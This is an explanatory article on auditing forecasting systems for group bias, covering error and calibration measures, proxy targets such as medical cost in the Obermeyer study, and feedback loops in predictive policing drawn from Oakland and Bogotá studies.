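# Bias Audits of Forecasting Systems, from Data to Published Forecast

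## What a bias audit of a forecast checks

A bias audit of a forecasting system is a structured check of whether the system's errors or effects fall systematically on some groups of people or places. Governments and companies use forecasts of disease, crime, medical cost, travel demand and weather to decide where to send money, staff and warnings. If the forecast for one district is too low year after year, that district gets less than it needs, and the problem may not show in the overall accuracy figures. An auditor therefore compares forecasts with outcomes for each group and looks for the source of any difference.

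Research on algorithmic fairness has focused mostly on systems that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to lend to them or detain them. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), few researchers have examined the fairness of models that predict a continuous quantity. Most forecasts predict such a quantity, either as a single number (400 hospital admissions next week) or as a range (300 to 550), and checking them for bias requires different measures.

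### The forecasting pipeline

A forecasting pipeline is the sequence from choosing a target, through collecting data and fitting a model, to publishing and using the forecast. In *Algorithmic bias*, the philosophers Fazelpour and Danks (2021) trace how bias can enter at each stage of building a predictive algorithm. Their running example is a university that wants to predict which students will succeed.

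The university must first decide how to define success. Suppose it chooses first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. The predictions may then count against those students in admissions or financial aid. Predicting second-year grades instead might have avoided this problem. Even flawless work at every later stage would not fix it. First-year grades are a proxy target here, a measurable quantity that developers forecast in place of the one that matters.

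Data can reflect bias in the world, and the way they are collected can introduce more. If racism at a university has held some students back, a model trained on its records will predict poor results for students like them. Even at a perfectly fair university, a survey of student needs that staff hand out at the counselling office misses everyone who never goes there. If the record of success includes informal judgements by staff, the model learns to predict those judgements, including their prejudices. This is called label bias, and it is especially important in forecasting because developers usually use the same kind of record to train the model and to score it.

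At the modelling stage, developers choose what to minimise, and a model with a low average error across the whole population can still have a large error for a small group. Once the forecast is in use, it can create a feedback loop by changing what people do, which changes the data used to train later models.

Bagattini and Shao (2025), in *Prejudiced Futures?*, apply these stages to time series, the repeated measurements over time that most forecasts are based on. In one of their examples, electricity demand, poorer households may use little power because they cannot afford it, and smart-meter data may under-represent them. A model that learns from such data can forecast too little demand in low-income areas, which can lead the supplier to provide too little capacity there and deepen energy poverty. Bagattini and Shao argue from the literature and give no measurements of their own, so how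 often this happens remains an open question. They also point out that conditions change after a model goes into service, a problem that audits of a fixed dataset do not face. A model that serves two groups equally well at first can drift until it no longer does, so a clean audit from three years ago is weak evidence about today's forecasts.

### Three meanings of bias

Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias as systematic deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or social. The word "bias" means little until the auditor names the standard, and in work on forecasts it has three different meanings.

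A forecast has systematic error if it is too high or too low on average. A forecast that is 10 percent too low in every district has systematic error, even though the percentage error is the same in each district.

Group disparity is a difference in error or benefit between groups. It can exist even when the average error is zero. For example, if a forecast is 20 too high in half the districts and 20 too low in the other half, the errors cancel out, but the districts with low forecasts still get less than they need.

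Finally, a flawed evaluation can give the wrong answer about a system, whether the system is good or bad. A look-ahead leak, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model, makes the measured skill too high. Poor audit data can also mislead. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending among parolees in Georgia and one predicting who has public health insurance in New York State, and deliberately degraded the data that the auditor received. When the true gap between Black and White parolees was 7 percentage points, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people and 25 percent of samples of 500. Audits using synthetic data, which organisations sometimes offer in place of real records to protect privacy, underestimated the disparity in every case where one existed.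 Both models gave yes-or-no answers, but small samples and missing records also cause problems in audits of numerical forecasts.

Auditors and developers can also deliberately produce a flawed evaluation. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) describes "fairness hacking", which is manipulating fairness scores by choosing the evaluation's settings, such as which people to include. Simson found that fairness researchers themselves often drop small groups when they prepare a dataset.

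### Why the usual measures need a yes or no

The common fairness measures are calculated by counting people who get a yes or a no from a system. A selection rate is the share of a group that gets a yes. A false positive rate is the share who get a yes among those whose true answer is no. New York City's *Bias Audit* rule for automated hiring tools, in force since 2023, includes a worked example in which a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent). The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher to get an "impact ratio" of 0.979. A forecast of 400 admissions doesn't give each person a yes or a no, so these rates can't be calculated for it.

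One remedy is to turn the number into a yes or no. For tools that score candidates, the New York rule requires the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show that this test can miss large differences. In one constructed example, two groups both have an average and a median score of 50, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 18. The median test finds the groups equal. If the employer hires only people who score above 60, however, almost nobody in the first group qualifies, compared with about 29 percent of the second. The problem also appeared in real data from a recruitment company that had built ten scoring models and used a cut-off of 50. In three of 20 comparisons by sex or ethnicity, the median test passed a model that failed at the company's cut-off.

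Avoiding the cut-off altogether is hard. *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks* (2024) describes the standard measures as computationally intractable for continuous quantities, so researchers have proposed various approximations.

A simpler objection to selection rates applies to many forecasts. Comparing these rates tests whether groups receive the same output, but a good forecast should often differ between groups. If one county has twice as much influenza as another, equal forecasts for the two would be wrong. An auditor therefore wants to compare the forecast's errors between groups.

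### Measuring error in numbers and ranges

The basic quantity is the signed error:

signed error = forecast − outcome

A negative value means that the forecast was too low. The mean of the signed errors within a group shows whether the system over- or under-predicts that group on average. To measure the size of the errors whatever their direction, forecasters usually take the root mean square error (RMSE). For n forecasts with signed errors e₁ to eₙ,

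RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

An auditor needs both the RMSE and the mean signed error. In an invented example, one group's two forecasts have errors of +10 and −10, and another group's two forecasts have errors of −10 and −10. The RMSE is 10 for both groups, but the mean signed error is 0 for the first and −10 for the second, whose forecasts are consistently too low. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the mean signed error plus the variance of the errors, so the RMSE alone can't separate consistent bias from variation in the errors.

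Stratification means computing a score separately for each group or place, and several fairness criteria build on it. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) measures unfairness as the gap between two groups' mean squared errors. *Fair Regression* (2019) instead sets a ceiling that no group's error may exceed. A forecast can meet the first criterion without meeting the second, because developers can close the gap by making the forecast worse for the group with the lower error, which does not bring the other group's error under the ceiling.

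*Error Parity Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes a criterion called error parity, which requires errors to have the same distribution in every group, not just the same average. The auditor first picks a type of error. Percentage errors suit places of very different size, since an error of 50 cases matters far more in a village than in a city, but they become very large when the outcome is close to zero. The auditor then uses a standard statistical test, the Anderson–Darling test, to check whether the groups' errors could all have come from one distribution. If not, the auditor shuffles the group labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones in the mean, the spread and two measures of the distribution's shape. The spread matters even when the means are equal. In an illustration with credit limits, men and women have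 the same mean error but the men's errors vary more, so some men get far too much credit and others far too little, while women are treated consistently.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris count a system as fair if the Anderson–Darling test finds no difference. That is too generous when data are scarce, because the test can easily miss a real gap. With tens of thousands of forecasts, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. The shuffling is also valid only if errors are interchangeable, but a forecast that is too low for a county one week is often too low the next.

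*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines calibration for numerical outcomes as follows: among all the occasions on which the forecast had a particular value, the outcomes average that value. When the forecast is 50 cases, for example, there should be 50 cases on average. An auditor has to check this within each group because, as *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) points out, a score can be calibrated for a whole population but not for its subgroups. If forecasts of 50 are followed by an average of 40 cases in cities and 60 in equally numerous rural areas, the pooled average is still 50, so the forecast looks calibrated.

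The idea also applies to ranges, which a forecaster may publish as quantiles. The true value should fall below the 90 percent quantile, for example, 90 percent of the time. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) states that this should hold within each group and for every quantile. Since a forecaster can often meet this requirement with uselessly wide ranges, auditors also use the pinball loss, a score for quantile forecasts that penalizes over- and under-prediction at different rates.

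A forecast can be calibrated everywhere and still fail a check for error parity. If disease counts swing more from week to week in some places than in others, the forecast's errors may be larger where the counts swing more. The auditor then has to judge whether better data or a better model could have reduced those errors. Mathematicians have proved that a similar conflict exists for yes-or-no systems. Fazelpour and Danks explain that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a system cannot in general have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions for the two groups. Someone has to decide which matters more on grounds other than statistics.

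### An invented example with two districts

All these error measures treat the recorded outcome as the truth, which can mislead when records are incomplete. In an invented example, districts A and B each have 100 true cases of a disease in a given week. District A records all of them, but District B records only 70 because tests are hard to get there. Coverage is the share of real events that a dataset records, so District B's coverage is 70 percent. The forecast is 95 for A and 70 for B.

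| District | True cases | Recorded cases | Forecast | Signed error against the records | Signed error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 95 | −5 | −5 |
| B | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 | −30 |

The reference truth of an audit is the record of outcomes against which the auditor scores the forecast. If the auditor uses the official records, the forecast for B matches them exactly and the only shortfall is in A. Measured against the true cases, the forecast misses 30 people in B, six times as many as in A. An auditor who relied on the official records would therefore pass the forecast for B, where it is worst, and any problem they flagged would be in A. If a health department divided 165 doses of a drug according to the forecast, A would get 95 and B 70, even though the two districts have equal numbers of sick people.

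A more accurate model would not help, since accuracy here means agreement with the records. Gursoy and Kakadiaris state that the ground truth must be "available, reliable, and unbiased", and in practice nobody can be certain that it is. To find the missing 30 cases, an auditor needs evidence from outside the pipeline, such as testing rates or a survey that tests a random sample of residents. This is a good reason to evaluate how people build an algorithm as well as the finished product, as Fazelpour and Danks advise.

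A similar problem can arise later, when an agency uses predictions to divide a budget. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) reports an experiment with predicted incomes of White and Black residents in two US states, under a rule requiring equal average benefits for the two groups. Even checking the rule exactly against the predictions was not enough to show that it held in reality.

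### What the auditor can see

Anyone with the published forecasts and a record of outcomes can compute signed error, RMSE and calibration by group, provided that someone saved each forecast as issued. Simple tables of these results cannot explain a disparity, but they can serve as legal evidence. Zaccour and colleagues describe a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowances. The institute had only counts of the algorithm's right and wrong decisions by group, but its analysis was still used in court as evidence of indirect discrimination.

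Training data help explain a forecast's bias by showing which people are missing and what the developers took as the outcome. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, warn against inferring much more, because developers can build many models from the same data, and these may differ in accuracy and fairness.

An auditor with access to the model itself can choose inputs and see how the forecast responds, including in situations that have not yet occurred. Cen and Alur regard this "black-box" access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, though they grant that it is not always enough. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) takes a stricter view and adds a category of "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and details of deployment. The stricter view is right for a case like District B. The model's forecasts would match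 the records however many queries the auditor ran, and the auditor would discover the missing cases only after learning how the district tests for the disease.

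## Forecasting medical cost instead of illness

The District B audit failed because the records were incomplete. An audit can also fail with complete records if they measure something other than what the forecast is for. The best-known case involves a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that the algorithm forecast medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

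### How the score selected patients

Care management programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments with a primary care doctor. They are expensive, so health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most. Identifying those patients would require estimating how each one would do with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they buy software that forecasts need. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

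The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. Its developers left out race. The algorithm's "risk score" was its prediction of a patient's total medical spending in the next year. The hospital in the audit automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It sent doctors background information on their patients above the 55th percentile and asked them to consider enrolment.

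### Comparing patients with the same score

The auditors obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients of a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. Many patients appeared in more than one year, which gave 11,929 and 88,080 patient-years. The auditors then held the score fixed. For an outcome Y and a score R, they checked whether

average Y among Black patients with score R = average Y among White patients with score R

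This check is calibration within groups, except that Y can be an outcome the model wasn't trained to predict. They ran it once with cost as Y and once with health, measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

| Outcome in the forecast year | Patients compared | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cost | At the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Medical cost | In the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
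| Active chronic conditions | At the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Costs differed by only 3 to 4 percent between Black and white patients with the same risk score, so an auditor who checked the forecast against actual costs would have passed it. At the enrolment threshold, however, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients.

Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier medical studies, the auditors calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6 percent difference in mortality and the HbA1c gap a 30 percent difference.

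The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. The gap was still $1,144 when the auditors held the specific illnesses constant. A model that predicts cost correctly must therefore rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient. Every patient in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients, but they could not separate these causes with their data.

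A comparison of selection rates would have been even more misleading than the check on cost. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of patients above the enrolment threshold, so the system would have appeared to favour them. But they were sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and 17.7 percent was too low a share given that difference.

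### Who would be enrolled instead

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the auditors simulated swaps at the threshold. They replaced a healthier White patient just above it with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the next two patients in line were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The second figure, which is often quoted, comes from swaps based on the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are unknown when a forecast is made. The swaps also went in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the threshold never moved up. For these reasons, the figure does not predict the results of a better algorithm.

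The auditors got a more realistic estimate by training three models of their own, which differed only in their target. None used race as an input. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They trained the models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

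| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients, but the patients it ranked highest accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as those ranked highest by the total-cost model.

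After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the new target included health, which was also used to judge the result. Neither analysis measured whether the newly selected patients would benefit more from the programme.

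### The data the audit needed

The comparison at equal scores requires the scores as the hospital issued them, each patient's race, and later outcomes from a source other than the target, but not the algorithm's code. The outcomes here came from insurance claims and from health records with laboratory results. The auditors also needed to know what the algorithm predicted to explain the gap, and they needed the same kind of input data to train alternatives. Outside researchers seldom get all of this for a commercial product. Privacy rules prevented the auditors from publishing the patient data, so they released a synthetic version, which other researchers have since used.

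Even people inside an organisation may not know what their software predicts. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, describes a team leader who can say only that a "risk engine" predicts risk. The auditor learns from the developer's promotional material that the software predicts cost. The guide recommends writing down the ideal target, meaning what the decision-maker needs to know, next to the actual target, and then testing the score against the ideal one. No automated check can do this, because someone has to decide what the forecast is for. In their work with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues found that bias came far more often from a wrong target than from a model that predicts the right target badly for some groups.

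### Is cost a legitimate target?

The 2019 paper did not name the product, but in October 2019 New York State's insurance and health regulators identified it as Impact Pro in a letter to UnitedHealth Group, which owned the software, as the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reported. The regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Its subsidiary Optum called the researchers' conclusions misleading and said that the cost model was "just one of many data elements" for selecting patients, according to Healthcare Finance News.

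The first reply is accurate, but it does not rebut the audit's criticism, because the audit had also found the cost forecasts accurate. Whether cost is a good target depends on the decision. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) accepts spending forecasts as an input to setting insurance prices and reserves, but warns that predicted spending alone may be the wrong basis for choosing who would benefit from more care. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money and cost was the industry's usual target. But they cite evidence that such programmes do not reduce total costs. The programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system that cared only about money would therefore do better to predict avoidable cost than total cost.

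The audit could check Optum's point about other data elements, because doctors made many of the enrolment decisions. At this hospital, their judgement did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9 percent.

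### When illness is under-recorded too

The audit's reference truth, a count of diagnosed chronic conditions, may itself be too low for people with less access to care, because doctors can record a condition only in patients they see. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with diabetes. A model trained to predict a doctor's diagnosis underestimated the risk of diabetes as measured by blood tests. It did so for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If the same happened at the audited hospital, the true gap in illness was larger than the recorded gap of 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and the audit understated the bias.

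Under-recording does not always follow that pattern. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, used records of 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to. The condition was missing from the records of 19 percent of participants with results in the diabetes range, 32 percent of those in the range for chronic kidney disease and 62 percent of those in the range for anaemia. Yet over five years, doctors went on to record anaemia more often in non-white participants than in white ones, by 14 percentage points, and more often in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived, by 11 points. The severity of the anaemia did not explain these differences. The participants were healthier and less deprived than the British population, and all had been registered with a general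 practice for at least a year, so people with the poorest access to care were probably missing. Even so, an auditor cannot assume which group's illnesses are under-recorded.

The gaps in the records also affected forecasts. Jeong and colleagues trained models to choose which 10 percent of people without a diagnosis to test. Depending on the disease, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 percent fewer cases than models trained on the blood results. Scoring the models against later diagnoses did not solve the problem. The anaemia model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst of the four at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia.

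Blood tests measure health better than diagnoses do, but they also have flaws. Jeong and colleagues note that HbA1c may be higher in Black and South Asian people than in other people with the same blood sugar level. This could explain part of the HbA1c gap in the 2019 audit, but not the gaps in blood pressure or kidney function. The agreement between several measures is the best evidence that the gap in health was real.

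*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical software before use, addresses this concern with three requirements for the auditor's measure of need. The measure must not derive from the training target, it must come from outside the model's data pipeline, and a clinician must be able to defend it. By that standard, the 2019 audit's laboratory results are stronger evidence than its counts of diagnoses, because the algorithm used earlier diagnoses as inputs. If two measures of need lead to different findings, *RISED* advises obtaining an independent one before drawing a conclusion.

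### Finding and correcting a poor proxy

According to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026), researchers still often use spending or the number of medical visits as proxy targets for health. Researchers have therefore recently looked for ways to detect a bad target early, or to limit the damage when no better one exists.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a check that developers can run before training the full model. It estimates how much data a small neural network needs to learn the patterns of each group's high-risk patients. If the amounts differ, "high risk" may mean different things for the two groups. With 1,024 patients and the same three targets as in the 2019 audit, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the target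 was total cost, but did not differ significantly when it was chronic conditions. Developers can use the check to rank candidate targets, but similar estimates for both groups do not prove that a target measures need.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts something it should not, such as race. In a university admissions example, the model passed for gender, but the test could not show that it passed for race. The method works only for yes-or-no outcomes, so an auditor would first have to convert a cost forecast into that form.

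When cost is the only target available, giving the model less information can help, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Using the synthetic data from the 2019 audit, they trained one cost model on everything available and another on current health alone, without past spending or demographics. At every programme size, the second model found more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. When two people are equally ill, higher past spending may mostly reflect better access to care, so including it improves the cost forecast but worsens the ranking by need.

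Removing demographic data does not always help, though. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a forecast of colorectal cancer in which the quality of one input, recorded family history of the disease, differed by race. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group. Developers therefore need to know whether the fault lies in the target or in the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also simulated forecasts that use arrests as a stand-in for crime. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about unrecorded crime but not others, and those assumptions could not be tested with arrest data.

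## Crime forecasts built on police records

A police force that forecasts crime has to train its model on recorded crime, which is a proxy target for crime itself. The record depends partly on where police go, because officers find some crimes simply by being there. A forecast that directs patrols can therefore create a feedback loop. Nobody has a complete list of crimes to score these forecasts against, so auditors have used a drug survey, simulated cities and, in one town, later police reports.

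### From past incidents to patrol boxes

Place-based forecasting predicts where crime will happen, not who will commit it. The best-known US product was PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed from a model of earthquake aftershocks. The company behind it renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation with Gizmodo, describes how the software worked. A police department supplied a feed of crime reports and chose which crimes to forecast. The software used only the type, place and time of past incidents. For each police shift, it marked 500-by-500-foot boxes, about the size of a city block, on a map. The company advised officers to visit the boxes when they had free time during a shift.

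The company's researchers published a version of the method. As Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, sets it out, the predicted rate of crime in box i at time t is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tₖ))

where the sum covers all past crimes in the box, each at its own time tₖ. The term μᵢ is the box's long-run background rate. Each past crime adds a temporary increase, whose total size depends on θ and whose speed of fading depends on ω. With invented values of θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary yesterday adds about 0.018 crimes a day to the predicted rate, and a burglary 30 days ago adds 0.001.

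The model produces a number for every box, but officers see only the boxes with the highest numbers. In the large US jurisdiction that Jabri studied, these were the top 24 in each district on each shift. Small errors therefore matter, because a slight excess of recorded crime can move a box from 25th place, which gets no recommended patrol, to 24th, which does.

### How a crime enters the records

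*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) explains that a crime usually reaches the database after someone reports it and the police then record it. The paper cites research on Kensington in which police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

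In the United States, victims reported 40 percent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020, according to Bureau of Justice Statistics figures in The Markup's investigation. White victims were less likely than Black or Latino victims to report violent crime. People earning $50,000 or more a year reported crimes 12 percent less often than people earning $25,000 or less.

These are national averages, and crime reporting can change quickly in one place. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a Milwaukee study which found that residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crimes after the media publicised police violence against an unarmed Black man.

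For offences such as drug possession, there is often no victim to make a report. The records then depend mostly on where officers look.

### Oakland's drug arrests and a survey of drug use

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used drug crime to test how much police records can differ from actual crime. They built a synthetic population of Oakland, California, a set of imaginary residents that matches the city's demographics. They combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a city grid, then compared these estimates with the Oakland police's 2010 drug arrests.

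Estimated drug use, adjusted for population density, was fairly even across Oakland. Drug arrests, however, clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, which had about 200 times as many as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each grid square. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all three groups. The algorithm had no information about race, so the disparity came from the records.

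The benchmark for actual drug use is an estimate. National survey answers may not reflect drug use in Oakland, and some people conceal their use, though Lum and Isaac argue that people have less reason to hide it from health researchers than from the police. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's account of the study, adds that the comparison assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. If many buy or carry drugs elsewhere, part of the gap between the two maps reflects where drug crimes happen. But such travel would have to be very common to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

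The study was also hypothetical, since Oakland's police were not using the algorithm. PredPol said it did not use drug offences or arrests in its forecasts, but The Markup later found that four US agencies had used the software to forecast drug crimes between 2018 and 2021. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said the company advised against this but left the decision to its clients.

### A feedback loop in numbers

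Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if patrols discovered extra crime. Each day they added 20 percent to the recorded crimes in the places the algorithm had flagged and fed the larger numbers back into it. Its forecasts concentrated increasingly on the places it was already flagging, although the simulation assumed no change in drug use.

In an invented example, areas A and B each have 200 crimes a month. Police patrolled A more heavily in the past, so the records begin with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Each month the police assign 80 patrol shifts to the area with more recorded crime and 20 to the other. Officers discover one crime per shift in either area.

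| Time | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 month | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| After 2 months | 220 | 80 | 73% |
| After 3 months | 300 | 100 | 75% |

If two equally dangerous areas, A and B, get 80 and 20 percent of the patrols, A's share of all recorded crime climbs towards 80 percent. Every month the police expect more crime in A and find four times as much there as in B, so the forecast appears to be right. An auditor with only these records couldn't tell that the two areas are equally dangerous.

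Dividing the shifts in proportion to recorded crime would stop the growth without correcting the original error. A would get 60 shifts and B 40, officers would find 60 and 40 crimes, and A's share would stay at 60 percent. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse a similar system, in which a weighted coin toss based on current crime statistics decides where a single officer goes each day. They consider policing effective if each area's share of the police matches its share of the crime. By that standard, A should get 50 shifts.

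Now suppose the model starts again and learns only from victims' reports. If victims report 40 percent of crimes in both areas, the model receives 80 reports a month from each, wherever the patrols go. The forecasts are equal and the feedback loop is gone. But if victims report 40 percent of crimes in A and 20 percent in B, the model receives 80 reports from A and 40 from B. A then gets 80 of the 100 shifts every month. The bias no longer grows, but collecting more data will not remove it.

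Experts and police told The Markup that the crime reports supplied to PredPol included incidents that officers themselves had reported.

### Whether patrols find crime or prevent it

The example assumes that patrols increase recorded crime. Vendors argue that patrols deter crime, in which case recorded crime would fall in patrolled areas and later forecasts would send officers elsewhere. Akpinar and colleagues review field trials with mixed results. In a randomised trial in Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots, and officers made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols, far too few to create a feedback loop through arrest records. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell.

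Jabri studied PredPol in routine use. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added burglaries to the crimes that determined its daytime patrol boxes. The software kept generating the old set of boxes in the background, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers saw before the change with similar boxes they did not see afterwards.

Sending officers to the boxes reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. Weaker evidence suggested that it increased recorded traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion. The effect of feedback therefore depends on which crimes go into the model. Feedback might correct errors in a system trained on burglaries but reinforce them in one trained on traffic or drug offences.

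The patrols also widened racial disparities in arrests. For serious violent crime, the disparity grew because arrests of white people fell. For traffic incidents, Jabri found suggestive evidence that arrests of Black people rose. These results come from one jurisdiction, but they concern forecast boxes that police actually received.

### A simulated city with a known truth

PredPol and the developer of a rival product, HunchLab, also responded to the Oakland study by saying that their systems relied on victims' reports. Akpinar and colleagues tested whether relying on these reports would make the forecasts fair. They used a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, covering the first half of 2014. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of residents who had been victims of crime ranged from 5 to 18 percent, and the share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13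 to 33 percent.

The auditors simulated six years of crime to match the survey's victimisation rates. They then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its real reporting rate. They trained one PredPol-style model on all the simulated crimes and another on only the reported ones, using about four years of data. For each of the next 189 days, each model selected 50 hot spots from a grid of one-kilometre squares. The auditors repeated the exercise 50 times. Because they had simulated the crimes, they knew the true crime rate in every square, which nobody can know in a real city.

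The model trained on all crimes selected about the right number of hot spots in each district. The model trained on reports selected only 20.4 percent of the correct number in Usaquén, where reporting was lowest, and 126.1 percent in Kennedy. The table gives the lowest true crime rate at which a square became a hot spot under the model trained on reports. The rates are averages, in expected crimes per square per day, and are artificially low because the auditors scaled down the population to save computing time.

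| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Lowest true crime rate for a hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |

A grid square in Bogotá's Rafael Uribe Uribe district needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in the Kennedy district to become a hot spot. The Usaquén district lost most of its hot spots even though it had the highest victimisation rate in the city.

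Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but it did not reliably identify the right squares, because it scaled every forecast in a district by the same factor. An audit that only counted hot spots by district could therefore have passed the corrected model. To fix the problem fully, the police would need to know the reporting rate in each square, which would take hundreds of small surveys.

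A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes, produced similar disparities, so the problem is not limited to PredPol's algorithm. The simulated crimes were generated by a process of almost the same form as the PredPol-style model, which favoured that model. This makes it easier to attribute the disparities to reporting, but real crime may not follow such a process.

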